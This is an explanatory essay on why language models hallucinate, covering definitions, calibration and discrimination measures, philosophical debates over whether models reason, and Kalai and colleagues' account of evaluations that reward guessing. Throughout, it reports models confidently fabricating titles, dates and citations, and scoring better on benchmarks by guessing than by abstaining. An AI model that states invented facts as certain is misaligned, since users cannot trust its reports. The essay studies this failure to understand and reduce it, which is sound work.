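# Hallucination, Reasoning and Self-Monitoring in Language Models

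## What do hallucination, reasoning and self-monitoring mean here?

Large language models are computer programs, trained on large collections of text, that answer questions and write prose, code and mathematics. They sometimes state something false as though it were established fact, which researchers call a hallucination. Some critics treat hallucination as evidence that the models do not reason. Others reply that people make similar mistakes when they answer without reflecting, and that models do better when they review their work. The dispute tends to confuse whether a model reasons with how well it monitors its own reasoning.

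Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a typical case of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). None of them gave the correct title or year; Kalai's dissertation dates from 2001. The models had not searched the web, so they relied on what they had learned in training. All three titles would suit a computer scientist in Kalai's field, so a reader who did not already know the answer would have had trouble spotting the error.

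### From next token to answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In free-running generation, this loop runs on its own, so every token depends on what the model has already written and no separate step reviews the text. Critics often call this autocomplete, but Kalai and colleagues think the label explains little, since people also speak one word at a time. The form of the output doesn't show how much computation goes into choosing each word.

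Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a large body of text, usually by having it predict each next token. In post-training, they shape the result into an assistant that follows instructions, often using ratings from people or other models. Developers often aim to reduce hallucination during post-training, but models still hallucinate afterwards, partly because of how tests score answers.

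A model can also write intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The model generates the chain in the same token-by-token loop, but a later line can correct an earlier one, so some review can happen before the answer appears. The term "reasoning model" refers to this training and leaves open whether the model reasons. Reasoning models can also get facts wrong, as DeepSeek R1 did when it supplied the Harvard dissertation.

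### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. Later it came to cover false statements about the world.

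The same sentence can be a hallucination under one of these usages and not under another. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if judged against the passage, but correct if judged against the real world. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify its standard of truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. For invented dates, titles and quotations, the relevant standard is the real world.

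Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. The broad usage covers any factual error, while the narrow one covers only confident errors. If ChatGPT had written that it was unsure but that the title might be "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", the title would have been just as wrong, but the narrow usage would not count it as a hallucination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defends the narrow usage on the ground that a suitably hedged error is "a hypothesis offered for consideration". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also defends it. The paper points out that nearly everything current models write is fluent, so fluency no longer separates one kind of error from another, whereas an error without a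 warning gives the reader no cue to check.

Published research often doesn't follow this view. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published hallucination rate may therefore include both confident errors and hedged guesses, and two such rates may not measure the same thing.

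"Hallucination" here means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, and a "confident error" is a hallucination given with no sign of doubt. A fabrication is a hallucination that supplies invented specifics, as the dissertation titles do. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". Confidence here describes the wording, which can be firm even when the answer is unstable. Kalai and colleagues asked another DeepSeek model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so each reply is a confident error, and the variation among them suggests that the model was guessing.

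A faulty inference, by contrast, is a conclusion that does not follow from the information the model had, even though the premises may all be true. Yona and colleagues leave such errors out of their account of hallucination, while *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, lists logical fallacies as one of its main types. Some cases are hard to classify. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the user's prompt, rather than an extrinsic one, which contradicts the training data or the outside world. But the question contained all the letters and the model miscounted them, so when asking whether models reason, it is better to treat this as a failed inference.

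Errors of fact and errors of inference can be hard to tell apart in a chain of thought. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) uses a second model to find the step where the chain went wrong and judge whether that step conflicts with the context or misstates a fact. If it misstates a fact, the second model writes a question about that fact, which the first model answers separately from the chain. Another wrong answer suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, while a right answer shows that it could produce the fact but still got it wrong during a longer argument. Gaps in knowledge became rarer as models improved, and were very few in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, but many errors remained on facts that the models could state when asked directly. A false sentence in a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

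### Three meanings of "reasoning"

People who argue over whether models reason often mean different abilities by "reasoning". The least demanding is problem-solving, which means reaching correct answers to new problems through intermediate steps. The problems must be new because a model could have memorized the answers to old ones. Tests of problem-solving measure results, so a system can pass them regardless of how it works internally.

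Reasoning as derivation is a stricter sense, in which the steps have to produce the conclusion. A student who copies an answer from the back of the textbook and then writes out correct working has not derived the answer. The natural test is to alter a step and see whether the conclusion changes accordingly. If an experimenter corrupts a step that the answer supposedly depends on and the model still gives the same answer, then the chain of thought did not produce that answer, at least in that instance.

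Reasoning can also mean responsiveness to reasons. A reasoner in this sense revises its views in response to relevant considerations, such as new evidence or a counterexample. These include reasons to doubt itself, such as a hazy memory or two attempts at the same sum that give different answers. This sense of reasoning is the closest to self-monitoring, and philosophers can dispute whether a thinker that never doubts its own work reasons at all.

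Recalling a dissertation title takes no intermediate steps, so getting one wrong reveals little about problem-solving or derivation. It could reveal more about responsiveness to reasons, but only if something in the model marked the title as a guess and the answer didn't reflect that. If nothing marked it as a guess, the model had no access to a reason for doubt, and the failure occurred at an earlier stage.

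### Monitoring and control

Self-monitoring means keeping track of whether one's own answers or steps are likely to be right. The idea comes from psychology, where it is part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided the mind's work into two levels. At the object level a person does the task, such as learning a list of words. At the meta-level the person keeps a running model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops something at the object level.

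Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A language model would fit this description if its internal activity indicated that an answer was unreliable and it gave the answer anyway. Conversely, a model instructed to end every reply with a warning changes its behavior without any information about which replies need one.

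Control can also rely on wrong judgments. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, college students decided when to stop studying each item by judging whether they would get it 100% right on a coming test. They stopped when they were sure, but then recalled only 49%. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, including how the reports are distorted, and don't assume that they describe the underlying process correctly. The same caution applies to a model's statement that it is certain.

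Computer scientists have borrowed this vocabulary loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found that many papers use "metacognition" to describe a model reviewing and revising its output. Revision alone is at most a form of control, and it shows monitoring only if the model is more likely to revise its wrong answers than its right ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

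To measure self-monitoring, researchers collect a confidence score for each answer. The score may be a number that the model writes out, such as "70% sure", or one that researchers compute from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*).

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model states 75% confidence in each of a large batch of answers and 75% of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

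Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show by example that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A model that is "60% sure" of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for all of them.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. In symbols, with C⁺ for the confidence of the right answer and C⁻ for that of the wrong one:

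AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

The second term, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) includes in its definition, counts a tie as half a win. The model that is always 60% sure ties every time, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect score is 1.0.

The opposite combination is also possible. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical participant who is 100% confident whenever right and 99% confident whenever wrong. These scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled. The table compares both cases with a more ordinary one. Each case has 100 answers, of which 60 are right.

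| Imaginary model | Confidence and results | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% sure | 60% on all 100 answers, 60 right | Yes | 0.50 |
| Sure of everything | 100% on the 60 right answers, 99% on the 40 wrong ones | No | 1.00 |
| Somewhat informative | 90% on 50 answers, 45 right; 30% on the other 50, 15 right | Yes | 0.81 |

Real models resemble the last row in discrimination but are often less well calibrated. In a multiple-choice test that Steyvers and Peters use as an illustration, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 and was overconfident. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, which is well above chance but low enough that filtering out errors also removes many correct answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by abstention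 meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%.

AUROC can mislead when used to compare self-monitoring between models. Servajean and Servajean point out that the evidence behind an answer also feeds the confidence in it, so a model that is better at the task can get a higher AUROC without being any better at judging its own answers. Psychologists correct for this with the ratio meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well the subject tells the two possible answers apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information available for the task, and a lower ratio means that they reflect only part of it. The method is designed for questions with two possible answers, so it can't be used for open-ended questions such as asking for the title of a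 dissertation.

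## Why would confident fabrication count against reasoning?

A confident error is primarily a failure of monitoring or control. To count it against reasoning as well, a critic has to explain how that failure is connected to reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points to the lack of any check on what a model writes. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater point to a lack of concern for truth. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, once pointed to errors so strange that nobody who understood the subject would make them.

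### One process for truths and errors

Marcus has warned about hallucination in neural networks since 2001. In January 2023 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that chatbots have "no conception of truth", a remark that the news site Mind Matters later reprinted. He gave a fuller statement in *Humans versus Machines*, a newsletter post that was online by October 2024. As an argument about reasoning, it comes to this:

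1. A language model produces every statement, true or false, by one process of reconstructing which words are likely in the context.
2. Nothing in that process checks whether a statement is true or an inference sound.
3. A system reasons only if it can check what it concludes.
4. So language models do not reason.

Marcus states the claims about a single production process and the lack of checking, but not the third premise, which the conclusion needs. He complains that models have no reasoning process reliable enough to guarantee their inferences, but a model could lack such a process and still reason, though badly. Adding the third premise makes the argument valid. The claim about a single process is then unnecessary, since a system with ten processes and no check would fail the same test. It does support the claim about checking, because if hallucinations came from a separate malfunction,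 the rest of the system might still be keeping track of the truth.

The phrase "likely words" describes a model's output but not how the model works out what is likely. In a carefully edited textbook, the most likely text after "17 × 24 =" is 408, and a reliable way to predict it is to multiply. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025), a book-length defense of AI cognition, uses the term "Just an X" sceptic for someone who dismisses such systems by saying what they merely are. To justify the dismissal, the sceptic must also show that a next-word predictor could not be doing arithmetic.

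Some experiments examine the computation directly. In one, described in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, Charles Jin at MIT trained a language model on programs that steer a simulated robot. Early in training, the model wrote random instructions. By the midpoint its syntax was right but its programs failed, and about three-quarters of the way through it was writing correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. Jin then used a probe, a second program that learns to read a model's internal activity, to look for the robot's position and direction. A probe can sometimes learn to solve the task by itself, so he changed the meanings of the robot's instructions to see whether the probe would adapt. It didn't, which implies that the language model had been tracking the robot.

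In another experiment, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi journeys. It gave usable directions, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its internal state contained flyovers and connections that don't exist. When the prompt included closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes. The same process, using a partly wrong map of Manhattan, produced both the good routes and the fabricated ones. Both experiments show that learning to predict sequences can produce more than a table of which words go together, but the models were trained on narrow tasks, so we can't infer from them how a chatbot answers a question about a dissertation.

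Whether the claim about checking holds depends on the system. A model that searches the web or writes a chain of thought has a chance to review its work, and experiments can measure how well it does so. In May 2025, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus still held that models never check facts. But he also wrote that models "on their own" may never do so reliably, which leaves open the possibility that a model combined with other software could.

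The claim that reasoning requires checking is about what reasoning is, so no experiment on language models can settle it. The claim is plausible if reasoning means responsiveness to reasons, but much less plausible if it means derivation, since a student who works through a proof correctly and hands it in without rereading it has still derived the result.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater published "ChatGPT is bullshit" in 2024. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the liar, who knows the truth and hides it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care either way. Fisher (2024), in a reply to them, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people are what make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that is so. Applied to reasoning, the argument has two stages:

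1. A speaker who makes statements without concern for their truth is bullshitting.
2. ChatGPT makes statements without concern for their truth, because its developers built it to produce convincing, humanlike text.
3. So ChatGPT is bullshitting, even when what it writes is true.
4. Reasoning about a question requires trying to get the answer right.
5. So ChatGPT does not reason about the questions it answers.

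Hicks and colleagues argue for the first stage, which ends at line 3. The second stage extends their argument, though they might welcome the extension. They restated their view for a wider audience in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, adding that they "strongly doubt" a language model understands what it says. Both stages are valid as written, so the dispute is over the premises about aims.

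Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT lacks concern for truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to tell the truth, and if it has any, they are to sound human. Fisher objects to the first case, because something with no mental states may not be the kind of thing that can be indifferent, or even a speaker, just as wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees isn't asking anyone to be quiet. This case also makes it difficult to draw a conclusion about reasoning from fabrication. Assuming that ChatGPT has no mental states may already rule out reasoning, and then its fabrications add no further evidence.

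The other half depends on what the system is for. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks earlier replies, including Fisher's, did not fully answer the argument on its own terms. He argues that the argument has implausible implications, and he distinguishes several philosophical accounts of what gives an artifact its function. If an artifact's function depends partly on what people use it for, then giving true answers is one of ChatGPT's functions, because people use it to look things up, but if only the original training task counts, its function is to predict text.

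Training records are evidence about whether a model is indifferent to truth, since they show which outputs developers rewarded. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and they compare models to students facing hard exam questions. This comparison fits poorly with indifference, because a student who guesses in an exam hopes to be right. A more direct test would use questions whose most common answer is false. A system that aimed only to sound plausible should tend to repeat that answer even when it had the information to correct it.

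*Language Without Propositions* (2026) shifts the argument from models' aims to their internal structure. It holds that current models have no internal representation of propositions as things that can be true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they generate. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) come closer to the opposite view, arguing that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. The two positions may not conflict outright, since a model could represent a robot's direction without representing any sentence as true. But they make the disagreement easier to investigate, because researchers can look for an internal state that tracks whether a statement is true and then test whether changing that state changes what the model writes.

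The weakest premise is that reasoning requires trying to get the answer right. Indifference to truth is a good reason to distrust what someone tells us, but it doesn't show that they can't reason. A debater assigned a side may not care whether the motion is true, but she can still draw valid inferences and spot a flaw in her opponent's case. Even the politician in Fisher's example may be reasoning well about what will please the crowd.

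Fisher proposes a definition that does not depend on a model's attitudes. A model is "mindlessly" bullshitting if it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. By this definition, a model bullshits whenever it generates text freely, but not when something checks its output first, even if the check is poor and the answer is wrong. Fisher's example is a question about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, an incident of which she knew no record. In October 2023 ChatGPT placed the incident at a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present. In November it replied that there was no widely known or documented incident like this. Fisher says that other users could still get false accounts afterwards, so the change may not have been stable. Under her definition, whether a model bullshits depends on whether the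 particular system checks its answers, rather than on its aims.

### Errors that look alien

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The strangeness of some errors looks like evidence for that description. Hofstadter made the case in *The Economist* in June 2022, using questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. One was when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt. GPT-3 replied that it happened in October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that the model was clueless. Extended to reasoning, the argument is:

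1. Anyone who understood what bridges and countries are would notice that the question is absurd, and would say so.
2. GPT-3 gave a date.
3. So GPT-3 did not understand the question.
4. Reasoning about a subject requires understanding it.
5. So GPT-3 was not reasoning.

This argument is also valid, but its first premise is open to doubt because it conflates noticing an absurdity with mentioning it. A nervous student might suspect that an exam question makes no sense and still write an answer.

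In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) give a more general argument, which does not rest on one odd exchange. They argue that if ChatGPT thinks at all, it is an irrational thinker, because it fails to treat its evidence as it should. Since thinkers are by nature rational, they conclude that ChatGPT does not think. The argument is valid, and its soundness depends largely on how rational a thinker has to be. A strict standard would exclude people, who often misjudge their evidence. But a list of fabrications is not enough to show that a model falls below a standard loose enough to include people.

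In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply that the argument fails and leaves open the possibility that models think purely by association, in a way that is neither rational nor irrational. This reply defends the claim that models think, but someone could accept it and still agree with the critics that they do not reason, because a mind that only associates is not responding to reasons.

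### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows English grammar. Similarly, an error in reasoning can come from a lack of the ability or from something that interfered with its use. Cappelen and Dever call inferring a missing ability from poor performance the "Performance–Existence Fallacy".

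The distinction would be an empty excuse if it covered every failure. Anyone who claims that a model is competent despite a failure should be able to say what interfered and show that the model does better without it. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski did this for the bridge question in a 2023 paper, which slides from the National Academies reproduce. He began the prompt by describing the answerer as a highly intelligent question-answering bot that would reply "Nonsense" to nonsense. GPT-3 then replied "Nonsense" to the bridge question and correctly named Barcelona as the host of the 1992 Olympics. Its first answer to the bridge question therefore did not show that it was unable to tell nonsense questions from sensible ones.

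Did the warning reveal an understanding of bridges, or did it make the task easy enough to do without one? A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reported similar results, defended Hofstadter with a calculation. Nonsense questions are rare, so before reading a question a model might give it a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. A warning might raise that to 1 in 3. Suppose that the model objects only when the chance reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The rule for updating is:

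new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Without the warning, the odds that a question is nonsense start at 1 to 9,999, so its wording has to favor nonsense by a factor of about 40,000. With the warning, they start at 1 to 2, and a factor of 8 is enough. A crude cue, such as how rarely "transport" and "Egypt" occur together in sensible sentences, might supply that much. The starting figures are guesses, but passing the test after a warning is still much weaker evidence of understanding than passing it without one.

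Other trials in the same discussion had mixed results. Given a similar warning, GPT-3 dismissed a question about the great-grandparents of Warren Harding, the American president, as nonsense, although the question is only obscure. When another commenter changed the settings that control how the software picks words, the model named the great-grandparents, apparently incorrectly. Commenters also reported that ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, seemed to handle Hofstadter's examples without a warning. Handling them without a warning is a harder test, but the questions had been public for months by then.

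Hofstadter later changed his view considerably. In a 2023 interview, discussed in the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. One commenter noted that this differed drastically from remarks he had published in *The Atlantic* a week earlier. He may still have been right about GPT-3, but he no longer treated failures like the one about the bridge as a sign of what such networks could never do.

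### Missing facts and mixed results

Even when a model gives a false answer, its inference may be correct. Suppose a model has the wrong year for someone's doctorate, 2005 instead of 2001, and concludes that in 2015 the person had held it for ten years. The conclusion is false even though the subtraction is correct. An error is evidence against reasoning only if the inference itself is wrong.

One fabricated answer can contain both good and bad parts. In the philosophy blog post *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, Hilarius Bookbinder describes asking the chatbot Grok about "13 monkeys in a blender", a phrase Bookbinder had just made up. Grok suggested that it might describe a chaotic situation, much like "herding cats", and cited a Reddit post that Bookbinder could not find. The suggested meaning is a fair guess at what such an idiom would mean if it existed, but the Reddit post is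 a fabrication. Bookbinder argues that errors like these are too orderly to be bullshit and come from filling gaps between real pieces of information, as people with severe amnesia do. The order does suggest that stored knowledge shapes the answer, but it does not rule out indifference to truth, since a practiced human bullshitter is orderly too.

Marcus's own explanation of one error has a similar structure. An AI-written biography called the American actor Harry Shearer British, which Marcus attributes to Shearer's name being grouped with those of entertainers and musicians, many of them British. Inferring "he is British" from "many people like this are British" is weak, and stating the conclusion as fact makes it worse. But people make the same kind of inference about strangers, and they use the same process whether the conclusion turns out right or wrong. Human thought as a whole produces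 both truths and errors, so a process that produces both can still be reasoning.

### Why the rate and ease of the errors matter

Marcus answers that such replies ignore how often models fail and how little it would take to catch the failures. He writes that a two-second search for Shearer's Wikipedia page would have exposed most of the errors in the actor's biography. He also cites a test of 60 questions in which the models received the CNN articles that contained the answers. They still hallucinated between 15% and 60% of the time, depending on the model. These figures describe systems from early 2025 or before, but the test's design is important because the models had the articles, so missing information can't excuse their errors.

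Frequent failures are also harder to explain as lapses in performance by a competent reasoner. One slip in a long calculation is weak evidence that someone can't add, but frequent failures on the easiest sums, with no distraction to blame, are good evidence. In an interview for a Communications of the ACM article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says of language models that "it works when it works". The article reports that switching the order of items in a query can produce a wildly different answer. This is more direct evidence about whether a model derives its answers than an invented citation is, because the order of the items shouldn't affect the conclusion.

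The same figures, however, pose a problem for the argument from a single process. All the models in the CNN test produced their answers token by token, yet the worst hallucinated four times as often as the best, so token-by-token generation can't explain the difference between them. A high error rate is evidence that a particular model is unreliable on a particular task. Extending that conclusion to every system that generates text this way would take a further argument.

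Marcus also takes no comfort in the fact that people make mistakes. He argues that the purpose of building intelligent machines is to have something that reasons reliably, and that human error "in no way takes away from -- or repairs" the limits of the current approach. This is hard to dispute as an engineering standard, since we wouldn't accept a faulty calculator on the grounds that children also make arithmetic mistakes.

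But defenders of machine reasoning can also use people as a counterexample. If a critic holds that anything that confidently makes things up does not reason, one person who does so and also reasons is enough to refute the principle. The critic can then narrow it to systems whose errors come from a different source than people's. Marcus does this when he says that people lie, misremember or fail to think things through, whereas a model has only the one process. The comparison then depends on whether the causes of the mistakes are alike, as well as the mistakes themselves.

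## Why do models make things up instead of saying they do not know?

The most detailed account of why models fabricate is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in *Nature* in April and extends the preprint behind the dissertation example. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to the paper, pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could remove them, but the tests that developers use to choose between models give more credit for a guess than for "I don't know".

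### From writing a statement to judging one

A model that writes only true statements must in some sense separate true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels a statement as valid or an error. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes has no errors. The other half are drawn at random from all plausible errors.

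Any language model can serve as the classifier. It assigns a probability to every statement, so we can label a statement "valid" if its probability is above a cutoff and "error" if it isn't. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. Theorem 1 then links the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of statements in the Is-It-Valid task that the cutoff rule labels wrongly.
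- V is the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- δ is the gap between two totals for the statements above the cutoff: the probability that the model gives them and the probability that they have in the training text.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, not the statements of confidence in its answers.

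The proof treats the cutoff rule's two kinds of mistake separately. The rule may accept an error whose probability is above the cutoff. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the Is-It-Valid task, but the model generates this one with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ. The rule may also reject a true statement whose probability is below the cutoff. Suppose such statements make up 40% of the training text. If δ is small, the model must also place about 40% of its probability below the cutoff. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each one below the cutoff gets at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

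The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. Suppose the training text never gives a person's date of birth and the model cannot abstain. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no evidence favoring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364. The rule therefore rejects every date, which is correct for the errors and wrong for the true date, so errᵢᵢᵥ is ½. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. By the theorem, the model errs at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.73%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

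The theorem allows for a model that always writes "I don't know" and so makes no errors. Such a model has a large δ, because real text contains answers far more often than admissions of ignorance, and this brings the bound to zero or below. Pretraining pushes models away from this solution. It minimizes the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to training text x. If the statements above the cutoff had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by a common factor would lower that average, so training tends to reduce δ.

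### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays.

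A model could memorize a birthday that it saw once, but facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many facts never appeared at all. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), treats the answers that the model never saw as if someone chose them after training, which is valid because the model's output can't depend on them. On such facts the cutoff rule does no better than a coin toss, and doubling its 50% error rate gives 100%.

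The full bound subtracts some corrections from the 20%. One is 2/364, about half a percentage point. Another is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This second correction is about half a point with a billion examples and 12 points with a million. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is therefore about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million.

Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text might not teach a model to recognize its own. The supplement describes a procedure that comes close to the lowest possible error rate for a calibrated model. It memorizes every answer in the training data and picks at random when it has seen none. It says "I don't know" only as often as that response appears in the training text for the same question, regardless of whether it has seen the answer.

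The estimate fits some hallucinations better than others. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and capitals appear many times in the training data. Publications also tend to appear many times, in reference lists, on websites and in CVs, but models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their simplest example of a poor model is a program that predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the program uses only "out of", so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". It gets at least half of these sentences wrong, although the pattern is easy to learn.

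### Why grading favors a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where pretraining taught it to produce a date. Most tests make this costly. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of being right. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so the expected score of a guess is 0.3 and abstaining earns nothing. If each error costs 3 points, the expected score becomes

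0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−3) = −1.8

and abstaining, which still scores 0, is the better choice. In general, if an error costs L points, a guess pays only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

| Points lost per error | Guess only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score, 30% chance | Expected score, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
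| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is small. WildBench grades replies out of 10. A fair reply that contains hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, so "I don't know" could score below a reply with invented facts.

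On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. The company's later GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and say that evaluations encourage guessing. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini, which declined most of these questions and lost accuracy as a result, is evidence that developers don't always follow the incentive.

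### Comparing two answers

If grading is part of the problem, a technique that reduces hallucination should score poorly under the usual rules and well under better ones. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

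Each cell in the table gives the result without this check, then the result with it. The published scores include a version that deducts one point per error, and subtracting this penalized score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right answers, scoring not stated | Wrong answers, scoring not stated | Score with one point off per error, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
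| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. In the errors that remained, the model judged its two answers to agree, so not every hallucination is an unstable guess. Such agreement would happen if the model had firmly learned something false.

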